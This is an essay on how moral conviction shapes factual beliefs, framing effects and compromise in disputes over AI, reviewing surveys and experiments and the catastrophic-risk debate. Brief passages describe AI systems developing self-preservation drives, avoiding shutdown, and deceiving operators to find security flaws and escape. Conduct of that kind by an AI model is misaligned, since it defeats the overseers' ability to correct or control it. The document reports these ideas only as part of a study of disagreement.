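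Gray and Schein (2016) introduced the child prostitution example in *No Absolutism Here* to argue that the question itself is misleading. People who say that child prostitution should be illegal whatever its benefits can't really imagine it having any, and they oppose it because it harms children. Likewise, opponents of genetically modified food think it is harmful. If a survey asks them to suppose otherwise, they must predict their reaction to a world they consider impossible, and people are bad at such predictions. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* also argues that people oppose this food because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value.

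Gray and Schein reanalyzed the 2013 survey to support their argument. They found that beliefs about risk predicted how strictly people wanted to regulate the food, and did so even better among absolute opponents than among other people. That relationship should have been weak among absolute opponents if they didn't care about consequences. But moral coherence could produce the same result. If people with the strongest moral objections adjust their beliefs about risk to fit those objections, the beliefs will closely match the laws they want. The survey measured everything at once, so it can't show which explanation is right.

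Some of the answers were probably careless. Fifty-six people in the 2013 survey said both that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that it should be prohibited whatever the benefits, and the researchers excluded them. Scott and colleagues also point out that many opponents probably eat genetically modified corn and soybeans regularly, perhaps without knowing it. They add that earlier research found people less committed to their protected values than they claimed.

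In a 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported that opposition to genetically engineered food responds specifically to arguments that address people's moral objections. If so, people who say "nothing would change my view" may only mean that no information about risks and benefits would change it. A company that answers a moral objection to its AI with another safety test might persuade nobody, even though its critics are willing to listen to a different kind of argument.

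These explanations can each be true of different people, and one survey question can't separate them or show whether someone will accept facts that are inconvenient for her side. A person who would ban open weights even if they proved harmless has less reason to exaggerate the number of attacks than someone whose whole case depends on that number. The first person can admit that there were few attacks and keep her position. Insensitivity to a policy's consequences could therefore, in principle, make someone more honest about the evidence.

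Liu and Ditto's results suggest that people rarely take advantage of this. They argue that people find it hard to defend a position purely on principle, because they also feel that the right choice should have the best results. So even people who say that consequences don't matter to them tend to believe that their position has the better consequences. In a dispute about AI, an opponent could reasonably ask such a person for the strongest fact against her own position. If she can name one and still disagrees, she is probably relying on a principle, and the two can stop arguing about data that would not change her mind.

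### Are researchers any different?

There are good reasons to expect researchers to weigh evidence more fairly than the public does. They learn to separate a result from its implications, they have to show their methods, and their colleagues earn credit for finding their mistakes. But in Liu and Ditto's survey, the factual beliefs of people who considered themselves knowledgeable matched their moral judgments more closely than other people's did. Knowing a field well may make it easier to find a study that supports what one already thinks. However, people who call themselves knowledgeable about the death penalty are not necessarily criminologists, so this finding doesn't show that real expertise makes the problem worse.

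Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *The Problem with Morality*, a review of the harm that moral convictions can do, claim that scientists are not immune. They repeat an argument by the psychologist Lee Jussim and others that some researchers played down differences between men and women because they thought admitting them would set back equality. Examples like this show that such bias can happen, but not how common it is. Identifying such examples also requires judging what the evidence showed, which is often what the researchers disagreed about.

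Surveys of scientists are more informative. In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) describe a survey of members of the Society of Experimental Social Psychology, in which respondents tended to disbelieve findings they considered undesirable. Liu and Ditto found a similar pattern among the public. Clark and colleagues also cite evidence that peer reviewers judge research more favourably when it supports their own theories and political views.

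The most detailed survey is by Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*. In 2021 they invited 4,603 professors at leading American universities, and 470 answered at least some of the questions. The professors rated ten controversial statements from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). One statement was that gender bias is not the most important reason for the shortage of women in science and engineering. Every statement received ratings of both 0 and 100.

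Political views helped predict which side they took. More conservative professors, most of whom were just less liberal than their colleagues, were more likely to believe nine of the statements and less likely to believe the tenth, that academia discriminates against Black people. This remained true after accounting for age and gender. The professors had similar training and access to the same research, so training evidently doesn't remove the connection between politics and factual belief. But the survey can't show whether anyone's values distorted their reading of the evidence, or whose did. The researchers also chose the statements because other psychologists considered them taboo, so disagreement about ordinary findings is probably much less political.

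The same professors strongly rejected moral grounds for suppressing research. Asked to rate how legitimate various reasons are for retracting a paper, they gave data fraud an average of 99 out of 100 and concern that the conclusions could harm vulnerable groups an average of 30. They also tended to feel contempt for colleagues who campaign to retract papers on moral grounds. Professors who thought a statement was false were somewhat more inclined to discourage research on it, but few wanted to discourage it much. So psychologists share a norm that evidence should be judged separately from its moral implications. They may not manage to follow it, since people are often unaware of what influences their judgment. Nine in ten of the invited professors didn't answer, so the real level of support for the norm is uncertain.

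### Evidence that colleagues never see

Researchers can also be open to evidence and still not see it. In the 2024 survey, professors who believed a taboo statement were generally more reluctant to share their opinion of it at work. Someone who judged the field by conversations at conferences would therefore underestimate how many colleagues believed these statements. Most professors worried about attacks on social media or being shunned by colleagues, and those with tenure worried as much as those without.

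Clark, Jussim and colleagues argue that scientists themselves cause much of the censorship in science. They define censorship as trying to keep an idea from an audience for reasons other than poor quality. They think the motives are often decent, such as protecting a colleague's career or preventing harm to a vulnerable group. Their paper is a review and a proposal for research, and it did not measure how common each motive is. Heterodox Academy's *New Paper on Scientific Censorship* (2023) mentions that 24 of the paper's 39 authors belong to that organization, which campaigns for open inquiry. These authors have a moral stake in the subject too, which is a reason to check their claims carefully.

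People can give technical reasons for a decision that has a moral motive, as a study by Ceci and colleagues shows. University ethics boards were more likely to reject a proposal to test for discrimination against white men than an otherwise identical proposal about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but did not apply them consistently. Similarly, a reviewer who believes that open weights are dangerous could demand more experiments from a paper that finds little added risk than from one that finds a lot, and she might not notice that she was doing it. Asking her to leave morality out of her review wouldn't help, because the review would already contain only comments about methods.

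Researchers sometimes have good reason to keep work from their peers. Clark, Jussim and colleagues allow that scientists may reasonably consider potential harm before they publish work that raises the risk of a pandemic, a nuclear war or another catastrophe. Some AI safety research could fit this description, such as a reliable method for getting a model to help build a biological weapon. Withholding the method may well be right, but outsiders then can't check the claim that the model is dangerous, and those who already suspect the company of exaggerating will have no reason to change their minds.

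None of these studies covers AI researchers, and the surveys of psychologists did not measure moral conviction. AI researchers are plausibly also affected to some degree, since psychologists have similar incentives and spend their careers studying bias. The effect probably depends on the question. In the death penalty experiment, moral arguments changed people's beliefs when they had no new data. Researchers who disagree about whether a test detects deception in a model can run it again next week, but they have no such check on whether AI will cause a catastrophe in twenty years, so their moral judgments have more room to influence those estimates. A direct test would measure researchers' moral convictions and forecasts, show them all the same new result, and check whether those with stronger convictions revised their forecasts less than the result warranted.

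Science can work even when individual scientists are biased. Clark, Jussim and colleagues note that rivals with opposite biases can expose each other's errors, so long as the field includes both sides and gives them a fair chance to publish. In the 2024 survey, 93% of the psychology professors placed themselves at or to the left of the political centre. AI research may have an advantage because it includes people with opposite moral views about openness and catastrophic risk, but they can correct each other only if they read each other's work.

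## Does moral wording itself make people less willing to compromise?

Researchers can randomly assign people to read a moral or a nonmoral argument, though they can't easily give someone a moral conviction. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt, Kogler and van Beest, 2022) reports experiments like this on hiring algorithms and crime-surveillance technology, which critics often call biased and intrusive. It is probably the closest existing test of how moral framing affects a dispute about AI.

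### Two ways to oppose an algorithm

The paper reports three online studies of Americans, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 participants. The first was about crime surveillance and the other two about hiring algorithms. Everyone read a neutral description of the technology, and every group except the control also read arguments against it and a factual example of its drawbacks.

The moral message about hiring algorithms used words such as "immoral", "harmful" and "bias". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?*, it focused on discrimination by age, gender or location. The surveillance study had two moral messages, one about harm and misuse and the other about violations of freedom. In each study, the nonmoral message was that the technology was expensive and inefficient.

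Participants then rated their support for the technology and their moral conviction about it. In the first two studies, they had answered the same questions a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each person's answers changed.

The table compares each message with the neutral description using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). A negative number under "support" means the message reduced support for the technology.

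| Study | Message | Support (d) | Moral conviction (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, surveillance | Moral (harm) | −0.44 | 0.24 |
| 1, surveillance | Moral (liberty) | −0.42 | 0.16 |
| 1, surveillance | Nonmoral (cost) | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| 2, hiring | Moral (harm and fairness) | −0.44 | 0.22 |
| 2, hiring | Nonmoral (cost) | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3, hiring | Moral (harm and fairness) | −0.78 | 0.55 |
| 3, hiring | Nonmoral (cost) | −0.67 | −0.20 |

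Both kinds of message persuaded people about equally well, but moral messages raised moral conviction in every study, while cost messages lowered it. The drop in the first study could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The effects were largest in the third study, perhaps because those participants had not committed to an opinion a week earlier.

The researchers found this pattern in their first study, while testing whether people who cared most about harm or liberty would respond best to a message about that value. The study found no evidence of this. They then preregistered the new prediction, putting it on public record before collecting more data, and it held up in both later studies, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

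In the third study, people who read the cost message became more certain of their opinions (d = 0.20) and more extreme in them (d = 0.44), even though their moral conviction fell. A critic who avoids moral language can therefore still make readers more certain of their views.

### Bargaining with an opponent

Only the third study measured willingness to compromise. Its main test was a bargaining game for real money, adapted from the one in *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations*.

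After reading one of the messages, participants said whether they supported or opposed hiring algorithms. Anyone who chose the middle of the scale had to pick a side. The researchers then told participants that they would be paired with someone who held the opposite view. Each participant picked one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to no use at all. The policy closest to the participant's own side gave the opponent none of the payoff, and each step towards the opponent's side gave the opponent another fifth, up to the full amount. The two players made a deal only if they picked the same policy, so a player who insisted on getting their way risked having no deal. The researchers measured compromise as the share a participant offered the opponent.

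People who had read the moral message offered less than the control group (d = −0.16), while those who had read the nonmoral message about cost offered about as much (d = −0.06, indistinguishable from zero). So the nonmoral message lowered moral conviction but didn't make people more generous to their opponents.

An effect of d = 0.16 is small. If offers in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen control participant would concede more than a randomly chosen participant who received the message about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. (The formula is Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.) This figure is approximate because the game had only six possible offers. The paper's standard error also implies a 95% confidence interval for d of roughly 0.01 to 0.31, so the true percentage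 could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 59%.

The main results for the game compare each message with the neutral description, but someone deciding how to argue needs to compare the messages with each other. The effects of the moral and cost messages differ by only 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. There is fair evidence that people concede less after a moral argument than after no argument, but not that they concede less than after an argument about cost.

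Participants also answered questions about two imaginary candidates for mayor who shared their position on hiring algorithms. One would reject any proposal that didn't match that position, while the other would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. The moral message raised support for the uncompromising candidate compared with the neutral description (d = 0.22) and with the cost message (d = 0.16). It didn't detectably lower support for the other candidate.

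When asked a similar question about two managers, people who had read the moral message were less willing to work with the flexible manager than people who had read the cost message (d = −0.25), but the results for the inflexible manager were borderline. Across the game and these questions, five of the ten reported comparisons were statistically significant, three of them only barely. The evidence mostly suggests that moral wording makes people less willing to compromise, but it comes from a single study.

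It also doesn't show that moral conviction caused the drop in concessions. The moral message also made the issue feel more important and more central to people, and either change could have made them bargain harder. Certainty and extremity are less likely explanations, since the cost message raised both without clearly reducing concessions. The moral message had a far larger effect on moral conviction (0.55) than on bargaining (0.16), so people can come to see an issue as much more moral and still bargain almost as before.

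### Moral words or moral facts?

The moral and nonmoral messages also differed in content as well as wording. One group read that hiring algorithms can discriminate, and the other read that they can waste money. A person could reasonably be less willing to compromise over discrimination than over wasted money, whatever the wording.

No group in these studies read an empirical version of the moral message. Such a version might report how often the algorithm rejects equally qualified men and women, without calling the difference immoral. An argument about cost is not a substitute, because it raises a different complaint. So the results don't show whether a critic of biased algorithms should keep her figures and drop her moral vocabulary, which is a more realistic choice for most researchers than changing the complaint.

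*Making It Moral* (Luttrell, 2016) describes three experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of the word "moral". The researchers asked people to write down their thoughts on a topic. They then told most participants that a computer program had analysed their writing and found that it reflected either moral concerns or something else, such as practical ones. In fact, the researchers had assigned this result at random.

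In two of the experiments, with 73 students and 100 online workers, people were told this about their thoughts on recycling and then read an essay against recycling. People told their thoughts were moral changed their opinions less, even when the essay included moral arguments as well as practical ones. In the other experiment, 138 students considered a proposal for a compulsory final exam. The moral label didn't change how much they liked the proposal, but it made their willingness to sign a petition or vote for it match their opinions more closely.

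Ohio State University's *To strengthen an opinion, simply say it is based on morality* (2016) quotes one of the researchers, Richard Petty, as saying that the moral label can strengthen "nearly any belief". Two topics and fairly small samples don't justify such a sweeping claim. The exam experiment also didn't fully separate moral from nonmoral thinking. Some people in the nonmoral group considered how their thoughts related to equality, which is arguably a moral value too, as trial consultant Sonia Chopra pointed out in a response to Luttrell's article.

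These experiments tested persuasion rather than bargaining, so they are better evidence about whether people come to agree than about whether they will compromise. The results suggest that if a researcher worries about open weights and her allies keep telling her that this is a moral stand, she could become harder to persuade even though nobody has given her a new reason to worry. But Luttrell warns that he and his colleagues did not test moral arguments or present a whole issue as moral. They also measured how much people favoured recycling, not whether people revised an estimate when they saw new data.

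### Do other experiments agree?

Marietta's earlier study, *From My Cold, Dead Hands* (2008), compared moral with pragmatic political rhetoric. People who read the moral version reasoned in more absolute terms and expressed more intense opinions on at least two of the issues. But Kodapanakkal and colleagues point out that the study had too few participants and did not directly measure moral conviction or compromise. It also had no neutral group, so pragmatic rhetoric could have caused the difference by calming people down.

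In *Leaders' Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support*, Van Zant and Moore (2015) compared moral, pragmatic and ambiguous justifications for policies and found no difference in how much people moralized the issue. Kodapanakkal and colleagues suggest that the justifications were too short to make people moralize it more. If so, a social media post that calls a company "reckless" once may do little to moralize readers' opinions, while a long essay on the company's recklessness may do more.

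Van Zant and Moore also found that moral language can benefit the people who use it. Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support* describes an experiment in which a chief executive promised to raise wages, giving either a moral or a pragmatic reason, and then couldn't afford to. His reputation suffered less if he had given the moral reason. Kreps and colleagues found that people punish leaders who abandon a moral position, but those leaders had changed their minds, whereas the chief executive broke his promise because of unexpected economic trouble. If that difference explains the contrasting results, an AI company that calls openness a duty might be forgiven if a new law stops it from publishing a model, but not if it decides that openness was a mistake.

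Moral messages may lead people to moralize an issue partly by making them angry. In the hiring studies, the moral message made people angrier and more disgusted, while the cost message did not. *How Emotional Frames Moralize and Polarize Political Attitudes* (Clifford, 2019) reports three experiments on new debates about food policy. Persuasive messages, particularly those that provoked anger and disgust, led people to moralize the issue and polarized their opinions. The effect of reading a single message lasted at least two weeks. Clifford's statistical analysis linked both emotions to moralization, but only anger to polarization.

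Analyses like this can't establish that emotion is what moralizes an opinion, because the same message that makes people angry also gives them reasons to object. Wisneski, Hanson and Morgan tried to change the emotions directly, in a large preregistered experiment that measured each person's moral conviction before and after. They made people angry but failed to make them disgusted, and moral conviction did not change. So anger alone may not be enough to moralize an opinion. People may also need a reason to think that somebody has done wrong, which a morally framed argument usually provides.

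An experiment on climate change is the clearest example of a study that looked for harmful side effects and did not find them. *Green and Good?* (2024) randomly assigned 715 American adults to read one of six messages. The control message was a short statement that humans are causing climate change. The other five each added an argument for action that appealed to care, fairness, purity, loyalty to one's group or respect for authority. Moral foundations theory, an influential account of moral psychology, treats these five values as the basis of moral judgment.

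The researchers had predicted that a message appealing to people's own values would make them angrier at the other side and less willing to have people from that side as friends or colleagues. They found no support for this. The choice of message accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in anger and 0.5% of the variation in willingness to associate with the other side, no more than chance would produce.

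One message, about fairness, did affect people differently depending on their politics. After reading it, extremely liberal participants were more willing to associate with people who disagreed with them about the environment, while conservatives were less willing. The researchers had not predicted this, and they ran many tests, so the result needs replication.

These results don't directly contradict the hiring study. *Green and Good?* measured people's moral conviction only before they read a message, and it did not measure compromise. None of its moral messages increased support for climate policies, and a message too weak to change opinions may also be too weak to cause side effects. Most Americans had also made up their minds about its topic long before, whereas Kodapanakkal and colleagues deliberately chose technologies about which people had relatively new opinions. Moral wording therefore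 seems likely to have the most effect on people who have not yet settled on a view.

### When moral arguments persuade better

Moral wording sometimes persuades people whom practical arguments don't, so critics have some reason to use it. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019) tested arguments against opinions that people held. Moral arguments worked better than nonmoral ones on people whose opinions rested on moral concerns, and worse on people whose opinions did not. For example, someone who recycles out of moral duty may be unmoved by the cost of recycling but listen to an argument that recycling causes harm.

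The same may be true of AI. If a programmer supports open weights because she thinks sharing knowledge is a duty, a table of security risks may not address her reason. A critic might do better to argue that releasing the weights would expose people to harm they never agreed to, which is a moral argument she can weigh against the duty to share. Someone who supports open models because they are convenient might find the table more persuasive.

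However, the evidence for tailoring the argument to the listener is mixed. Kodapanakkal and colleagues looked for a similar matching effect in their surveillance study and didn't find one.

Moral reframing means supporting a position with the listener's moral values instead of one's own. Feinberg and Willer (2015) tested it in six studies on issues including same-sex marriage, health care and military spending. They found that people usually argue from their own values even when trying to persuade the other side, and that arguments based on the other side's values are typically more effective. For instance, American conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage when they read that same-sex couples are "proud and patriotic Americans". The reframed arguments seemed to work by making the position look more compatible with the listener's values.

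Some later work supports this. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (2023) reports two experiments with 4,138 participants in total, one of which used a nationally representative sample. A presidential candidate with a left-wing economic programme won more support when he presented it in terms of values such as patriotism.

Results on the environment have been less encouraging. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, by Wolsko and colleagues (2016), reported that appeals to patriotism and similar values could narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated that work in two preregistered studies in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, and found that appeals to conservative values did not bring the two sides' attitudes or intentions closer together. *Moral Framing Effects on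 Environmental Attitudes* (2025) revisited an environmental study by Feinberg and Willer in a more collectivist culture. Arguments about care and about sanctity both increased donations, but the care argument was otherwise ineffective, and the researchers thought culture might explain why.

An advocate who reframes her message can also lose support from her own side. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes an experiment in which people read a message from a campaign group and said whether they would share it on social media. Liberals were less willing to share a message for abortion rights when it appealed to the sanctity of the family and social order than when it appealed to individual rights. Conservatives were about equally willing to share either version of a message against abortion rights.

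A safety researcher trying to persuade supporters of open weights could face the same problem. She might argue that people who value openness should want some limits now, because a catastrophe caused by an open model would lead governments to shut down open development altogether. This appeals to her opponents' values, but her allies may dislike an argument that treats openness as worth protecting. Their dislike wouldn't matter in a private conversation, but it would in a public letter, where she needs their signatures.

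A message can also persuade people without making them easier to bargain with. In the hiring study, the moral message changed people's opinions and made them concede less. If a reframed argument has the same effect, it could win over some opponents and leave them as unwilling to compromise as the people who persuaded them. That may satisfy an advocate who is sure she is right, but not a mediator, who needs people on both sides to accept less than they want. None of the reframing experiments described here measured willingness to compromise.

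### From one message to a running dispute

Recent meta-analyses show that moral appeals can affect behaviour, but they provide little evidence about compromise, because a reminder that gets someone to donate is very different from an accusation in an argument between experts. *Forced to Face the Truth*, by Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, combined more than 400 studies of moral reminders, such as messages that urge people to act for the good of others. The average effect was 0.24 on a scale very similar to Cohen's d, and the reminders significantly backfired in 12% of the studies. Another meta-analysis, *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), describes the earlier evidence on whether such appeals change behaviour as mixed. The bargaining result from the hiring study also appears to have no published replication.

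The experiments could understate the effect of moral wording in public debate, because each participant typically read one message, whereas people who follow AI disputes may read moral arguments every day for years. Kodapanakkal and colleagues suggest that repeated messages could have larger effects, though they did not test this. Moral language also spreads further than plain language on social media. Brady (2025) combined 27 studies from five laboratories, with about 4.8 million observations, and found that each additional moral-emotional word was associated with a 12% higher chance of a message being shared. Someone who learns about open weights from social media would therefore see more moral language than the average participant in the debate writes. However, the effect on bargaining could fade as people get used to moral language, and no experiment has run long enough to test this.

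Unlike the players in the bargaining game, real opponents also read each other's words. *Making Moral Arguments*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes studies in which people thought speakers had more moral conviction when they justified their views by appealing to rights, duty and justice than when they appealed to harms and benefits. So if a researcher writes that a company has no right to release a model, the company may conclude that she will never accept any release and stop making offers, even though she might have accepted a release with some safeguards. Moral wording could therefore block a compromise without making anyone less willing to accept one.

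The messages in the hiring study also criticized a technology, not the people who disagreed about it. They didn't accuse participants who supported hiring algorithms of being complicit in discrimination. Many of the angriest exchanges about AI do involve personal accusations, which could easily have a larger effect than a moral argument about an algorithm. The accusations could also work differently, since a person who feels insulted may refuse a deal out of resentment, without changing how strongly she sees the issue as a moral one.

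Other differences make the results harder to apply to experts. The players in the game bargained once, for a small payment, with a stranger. AI researchers who disagree will meet again at conferences and may review each other's papers, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms. They also know far more about the subject than a participant who has just read a few paragraphs. Most have probably heard the moral arguments on both sides many times, so one more essay that calls open release reckless is unlikely to change how they bargain. It is more likely to affect a legislator or student reading about open weights for the first time.

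## Is the dispute over catastrophic AI risk about facts or values?

If people who argue about AI catastrophe already wanted the same things, they would disagree mainly about what will happen. Better evidence could in principle bring their estimates together, and they could more easily do without moral language. But if they differ over which risks are worth taking, dropping the moral language would only hide the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues examined eight years of podcast interviews to find out where the disagreement lies, using their scheme that separates current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

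### Where two arguments part

The researchers analyzed the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, almost 500 episodes. Language models first summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises. Where an argument had a gap, the models added the premise that the speaker seemed to take for granted. Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, did each step independently, and a third, from OpenAI, compared their answers and made the final choice. This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk, here meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe.

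The models paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. Many of the speakers had never talked to each other. The models classified the two conclusions as inconsistent with each other in 82% of the pairs. For these pairs, they listed the points where the two arguments made incompatible claims.

They then looked for root disagreements, which do not depend on any other. To find them, they imagined that the speakers had settled one point and asked whether their disagreement on another would disappear. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a bridge will last ten more years and about whether to close it. If agreeing on the first question would end the argument over the second, only the first is a root.

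The table compares the average make-up of the root disagreements about existential risk with that of all the premises in the same arguments.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Forecasts caused more than twice as many root disagreements as their share of the premises would predict, while current facts caused about half as many. Values also caused fewer than their share would predict, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points). So the guests often mentioned values when they talked about extinction, but they contradicted each other about values less often than about what AI will do.

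### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Roman Yampolskiy concluded that guaranteeing permanent control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The models that compared their views found seven disagreements and classed three as root disagreements.

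One root of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is a forecast about how AI will develop. LeCun expects systems as smart as a cat to come first, then somewhat smarter ones, with engineers adding safeguards at each stage. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, eventually rewrite themselves, and encounter malicious people. Another root is causal. LeCun thinks that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use the good ones against them, whereas Yampolskiy thinks a catastrophe that ends humanity would leave no second chance. The last root, which the models classed as factual, is whether the history of technology is a good guide. LeCun points out that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, but Yampolskiy doesn't think this pattern covers mistakes nobody can recover from.

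According to the models, the other four disagreements all depend on the forecast. For example, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades of adjustment. This comparison makes sense only if there is time to adjust AI as well.

That classification is debatable. Yampolskiy also argues that permanent safety would require software with no bugs for a hundred years or more, and that no test can fully verify a system that modifies itself. He could believe both even if he accepted that AI will develop slowly. The two men may also be applying different standards. LeCun says the risk is manageable, and Yampolskiy says safety is impossible to guarantee. Both claims can be true at once, as they are of aeroplanes. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they may disagree about what chance of it is acceptable, which is partly a question of values.

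Koçak and colleagues describe the three roots as researchable questions, which is fair for the speed of development because people can watch it as it happens. Whether good AI systems could stop a rogue one is harder to research, because a decisive test could be the catastrophe itself, and simulations and small incidents provide only indirect evidence.

### When values matter more

The researchers applied the same method to the debate over how AI companions affect human relationships. In that debate, only 26% of the opposing pairs contained conclusions that one person could not hold at the same time, which suggests that the two sides were often talking about different things. Values accounted for 33.4% of all disagreements, compared with 25.6% of premises, and definitions also appeared more often than expected. Neither excess was statistically significant, since this debate had only 36 optimistic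 and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Causal claims were still the most common root of disagreement.

People can disagree about values without disputing the facts. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes the AI companion Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better immediately. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist and podcast host, didn't dispute her measurements, but he preferred real human interaction and thought it undesirable to replace it. More data like Kuyda's would give him no reason to change his mind. If the dispute over extinction were like this one, more research on AI risk would do little to resolve it.

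### What the podcast could hide

Fridman's guests are mostly scientists, technologists and entrepreneurs, and his podcast tends to focus on technical arguments. People who object to AI mainly on moral grounds may be less likely to appear on it, or may talk more about mechanisms when they do. The results therefore describe how one set of prominent people argues in one setting.

The coding is also only partly tested. Two doctoral students compared 200 of the extracted arguments with the summaries they came from and accepted 196 without reservation. This shows that the models extracted arguments accurately. But the students did not check how the models classified disagreements or chose the roots, and the main result depends on both.

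One objection is that people often leave their values unstated, so a study of what they say could mistake silence for agreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models reconstructed unstated premises, so values that a speaker had only assumed could still count as disagreements, as they did in the debate on companions. They add that the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, where hidden values had every chance to come out, also found little conflict over values.

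The reply is reasonable, but the models can supply only the values that an argument needs to reach its conclusion. An argument that extinction is likely doesn't need a premise about how many cures for disease would justify a small chance of it. The researchers also compared conclusions about the risk itself, but not the 157 conclusions about regulation, where speakers had to say what society should do and values probably matter more.

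The researchers also acknowledge that the stated reasons may not be the real ones. If moral judgments can change factual beliefs about AI, as they did in Liu and Ditto's death penalty experiment, the transcript would show only the disagreement about forecasts and not the moral judgments behind it. So the study is good evidence of what these people argue about, but weaker evidence of why they disagree.

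### Are sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

A simpler explanation is that many experts dismiss the danger because they have never looked closely at the arguments that it is real. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to explore this. Two thirds were academics and about a tenth worked on AI safety.

Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Koçak and colleagues found much the same division among podcast guests, between those who see AI as something its makers design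 and those who see it as something that emerges in ways its makers can't foresee.

Many respondents did not know basic ideas from safety research. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Respondents who were more familiar with safety ideas also tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

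Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises of safety research. His data are consistent with this but don't establish it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample, most of them from a single fellowship, were both well informed and very concerned. About 90% of the people Field invited did not respond.

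The survey also included a small experiment, which gives better evidence about cause. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, including a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. A few minutes of reading can't replace familiarity with a subject, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey. Still, one might have expected a larger change if sceptics had only lacked the basic argument.

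Some respondents understood what they had read but rejected the kind of evidence it offered. One dismissed a passage as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected similarly on the podcast, arguing that claims about AI destroying humanity cannot be tested. The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the steps by which a system might deceive its operators, find security flaws and escape. Koçak and colleagues observe that the two men partly disagree about what counts as evidence. Their scheme has no separate category for this, and the models recorded it as a disagreement about facts. Explaining the argument again or adding more scenarios would probably not persuade someone who doesn't accept scenarios as evidence.

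The survey also supports the idea that many people on both sides share some values. Although 43% of respondents thought that people overstate the catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. But respondents' wishes and beliefs were also correlated. Those who wanted the world to build AI that outperforms humans soon gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn AI off, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. People may want AI sooner because they think it is controllable, or wanting it may lead them to think so.

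### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now based mainly on forecasts could become conflicts of identity and value. Some public arguments about how fast to develop AI already include accusations. In a 2023 manifesto for techno-optimism, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths an AI could have prevented are a form of murder if someone kept that AI from existing.

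The factual part of this claim is a forecast that AI will save many lives, and fewer if it is developed more slowly. A full test would also have to count the lives that faster development endangers. The forecast is about as hard to test as the extinction warnings that Andreessen calls untestable.

The word "murder" adds the value judgment that blocking a technology which would have saved someone is as bad as killing them. If a regulator asks for another year of safety trials on a drug that turns out to work, patients may die waiting for it, but few people would call her a murderer. The word also normally implies an intention to kill, whereas people who want to slow AI are generally trying to prevent deaths. So someone could accept Andreessen's forecast completely and still reject the accusation.

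Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes the opposing side in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), though he does not address Andreessen. He accepts that delay harms people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He and Andreessen both want to save lives, and they disagree largely about how much danger a slowdown would remove and how many cures it would delay. They could make rough estimates of both, but a person accused of murder is more likely to defend his character than to discuss estimates.

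### "Not a safe AI company"

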